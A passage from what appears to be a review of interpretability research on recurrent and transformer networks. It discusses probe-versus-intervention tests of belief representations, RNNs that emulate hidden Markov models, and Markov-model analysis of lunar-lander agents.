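A linear map that decodes the belief accurately may still rely on activations that the network doesn't use. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, tested this on the Mess3 transformer trained by Shai and colleagues. They shifted its activations along directions given by a regression to make them represent a new belief, then compared the network's next output with the one that belief implies. Such a test is exact when the process that generated the data is known. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) points out that if an intervention makes the network certain of one hidden state at the current step, the output should equal that state's emission distribution.

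Emneby and colleagues compared ordinary regression with ridge regression, which penalises large weights, and with a direct search for directions that have the right effect.

| Method | Decoding error | Error after intervention | Variance of activations along the directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 |
| Ridge regression | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 |
| Direct search | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 |

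Ordinary regression decoded the belief best by far, but moving the activations in its directions barely changed the output. The reason lies in the weight that a regression gives to each independent direction:

weight = covariance with the belief / (variance + penalty)

Suppose one direction has a variance of 5 and a covariance of 0.5 with the belief, while another has a variance and covariance of 0.00001. Without a penalty, their weights are 0.1 and 1, so the direction that barely varies gets ten times the weight of the other. A penalty of 0.001 leaves the first weight at about 0.1 but cuts the second to about 0.01.

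More data would not have solved the problem, because the regression already included every sequence of up to eight letters. Emneby and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the penalty's strength by its results under intervention. With the ridge penalty, changing the network's encoded beliefs had nearly the predicted effect, which also strengthens the case that the network uses them.

Interventions can work in recurrent networks too. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026), a navigation agent started an episode with a hidden state from a run in which it had already settled on a solution. It typically converged in about 50 steps instead of 250. Randomising the dimensions most correlated with the task removed this advantage, while randomising the uncorrelated dimensions had no effect.

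### Networks that imitate Markov models

The networks in these prediction experiments receive observations and have to infer something about their source. A network that only generates data has no such need, and its hidden state can work very differently from the process it imitates. Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, trained simple ReLU networks to generate the same kinds of sequences as hidden Markov models. The only input was Gaussian noise ε_t:

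s_t = ReLU(W s_{t-1} + U ε_t),  output scores = A s_t

The scores set the probabilities of three possible outputs. Training compared batches of generated sequences with batches from the Markov model, because two random processes can match statistically without producing the same sequence. The main networks, with 150 units and 100 noise inputs, closely reproduced the Markov models' output frequencies and the probabilities of moving from one output to another.

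In the simplest target, each of two states nearly always emits its own output and has a 5% chance of switching at each step. The network's activity always settled at a single fixed point without noise, but with noise it moved around a closed orbit with two slow regions, one for each output. It did not jump between two stable fixed points, as one might expect. An analyst who looked only for fixed points would have missed this mechanism.

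Torre and colleagues divided the orbit into three kinds of zone. In the slow regions, the state stayed for more than eight steps on average before the most probable output changed, and its path depended on the noise. The state then entered "kick-zones", where small disturbances could start a switch. In the third kind of zone, it moved to the other slow region almost regardless of the noise.

They traced the switches to two groups of three units, which they call kick neurons. These units were silent in one slow region and came close to their activation threshold in the kick-zone. Each group started switches in one direction. Two larger populations accumulated noise over time and pushed the kick neurons towards or away from the threshold.

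The researchers tested this explanation by intervening on the network. The network stayed in its current slow region when they silenced the kick neurons or blocked the noise that reached those neurons through the larger populations. Doubling the kick neurons' activity made the state overshoot the other region, while similar changes to unrelated units left the switching intact.

Networks that imitated a fully connected or cyclic Markov model had several orbits, each joining a pair of slow regions. But when Torre and colleagues lengthened a chain of states from two to five, the network gained no slow regions. It produced the intermediate output probabilities by changing the angle between the orbit and the directions that determine the output.

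The design of the chains may be part of the reason. Torre and colleagues made the states in longer chains switch more often, to keep the probability of crossing the whole chain in the fewest possible steps at 5%. By their formula, a middle state in the five-state chain lasts only about 1.06 steps on average, so a slow region would have little to represent. A chain with long-lived middle states would be a better test of whether networks merge states.

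Even the two-state network shows that a network can match a process's outputs without sharing its latent mechanism. A Markov model fitted to the network's output could give the right states and switching probabilities, but the network has no pair of stable states, and its dynamics involve no fresh random choice at each step.

For premise 6, the more important result is that the researchers found the mechanism afterwards and confirmed it by intervention. They did this in small networks, with symmetric Markov models and at most three outputs.

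### Markov models of a lunar lander

Fitting Markov models to network states is still a way to look for structure. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used it in *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* to study agents that land a simulated spacecraft. (This is Jiyi Wang's group, not the one behind the Gumbel dynamics model.) Dale's principle is the observation that a biological neuron either excites or inhibits the neurons it connects to. In their network, each unit's outgoing recurrent weights share a sign, which training can change. The network therefore separates excitatory from inhibitory units, but it does not separate transition from emission.

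They fitted five-state Markov models to the hidden states of trained agents and compared the resulting Markov states with phases of flight defined by fixed rules. For example, "touchdown preparation" means that the lander is low, slow and nearly upright, with no leg on the ground. They measured agreement with normalised mutual information, which is 0 when two sets of labels are unrelated and 1 when they match perfectly. The constrained networks scored substantially higher than ordinary ones, and their Markov states lasted longer. The ordinary networks' activity had collapsed into a cycle that repeated about every four steps, in episodes of about 500 steps.

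The Markov model's fit would not have reliably indicated whether the states were meaningful here. For the part of the agent that estimates future reward, the ordinary network's states gave the higher likelihood on the training data but had almost no relationship to the phases of flight.

The comparison doesn't show that ordinary recurrent states are generally uninformative. With the learning rates used for this analysis, the ordinary agent had an average reward of −6, compared with 45 for the constrained agent. The ordinary agent often hovered near the ground and rarely reached the landing phases, so its states had fewer phases to reflect. A fairer test would compare agents that fly equally well. Wang and colleagues also didn't change the hidden states to see whether the agents would behave as if they were in a different phase.

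### Building structure in or finding it afterwards

*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches more directly. One kind of agent was an ordinary recurrent network trained only on reward. In the other, a recurrent network trained with the ELBO to predict observations and rewards produced an explicit posterior, and a separate network used that posterior to choose actions. The tasks included choosing between two slot machines with unknown odds, where exact beliefs are available for comparison.

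Kuo and colleagues consider decoding too weak a test because it works in only one direction. Suppose an agent remembers the order of its wins and losses on each machine. The exact belief depends only on the totals, so it can be decoded perfectly from the agent's state, but the state can't be reconstructed from the belief. They therefore trained maps in both directions and checked whether the mapped states also led to the same behaviour.

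The explicit posterior was closer to the exact beliefs, even in tasks where both agents acted optimally. This suggests that built-in structure makes beliefs easier to recover, but the two agents also had different training objectives. An agent trained only on reward needs only the information that affects its actions. A recurrent network trained to predict, like those of Riechers and colleagues, would be a better comparison.

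Which approach works better depends on the standard used to judge interpretability. When nobody knows the true process, states are easier to name in a model with built-in structure, because the emission model describes each one. Analyzing an ordinary network after training requires candidate names from elsewhere, such as exact beliefs or phases of flight. But built-in labels can be wrong. *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) replaces an agent's hidden state with one quantity meant to represent what the agent believes and another meant to represent its uncertainty. Whether the second quantity measures uncertainty still has to be tested.

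Separation is neither sufficient nor necessary for recovery. Klushyn and colleagues' fully separated model almost completely missed a pendulum's velocity after ordinary training, while unseparated LSTMs recovered the beliefs for Mess3 almost perfectly. The tasks were different, so these results don't show which approach is more reliable.

Separation alone doesn't make a network readable, because readability depends on the transition function. Understanding the State Space LSTM's dynamics would take the same kind of work that Torre and colleagues did.

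A strictly separated model has an advantage for interventions because its emission model gives the immediate effect of changing z_t. In an ordinary network, researchers first have to find which directions in the hidden state to change, and the most accurate decoder can give the wrong ones.
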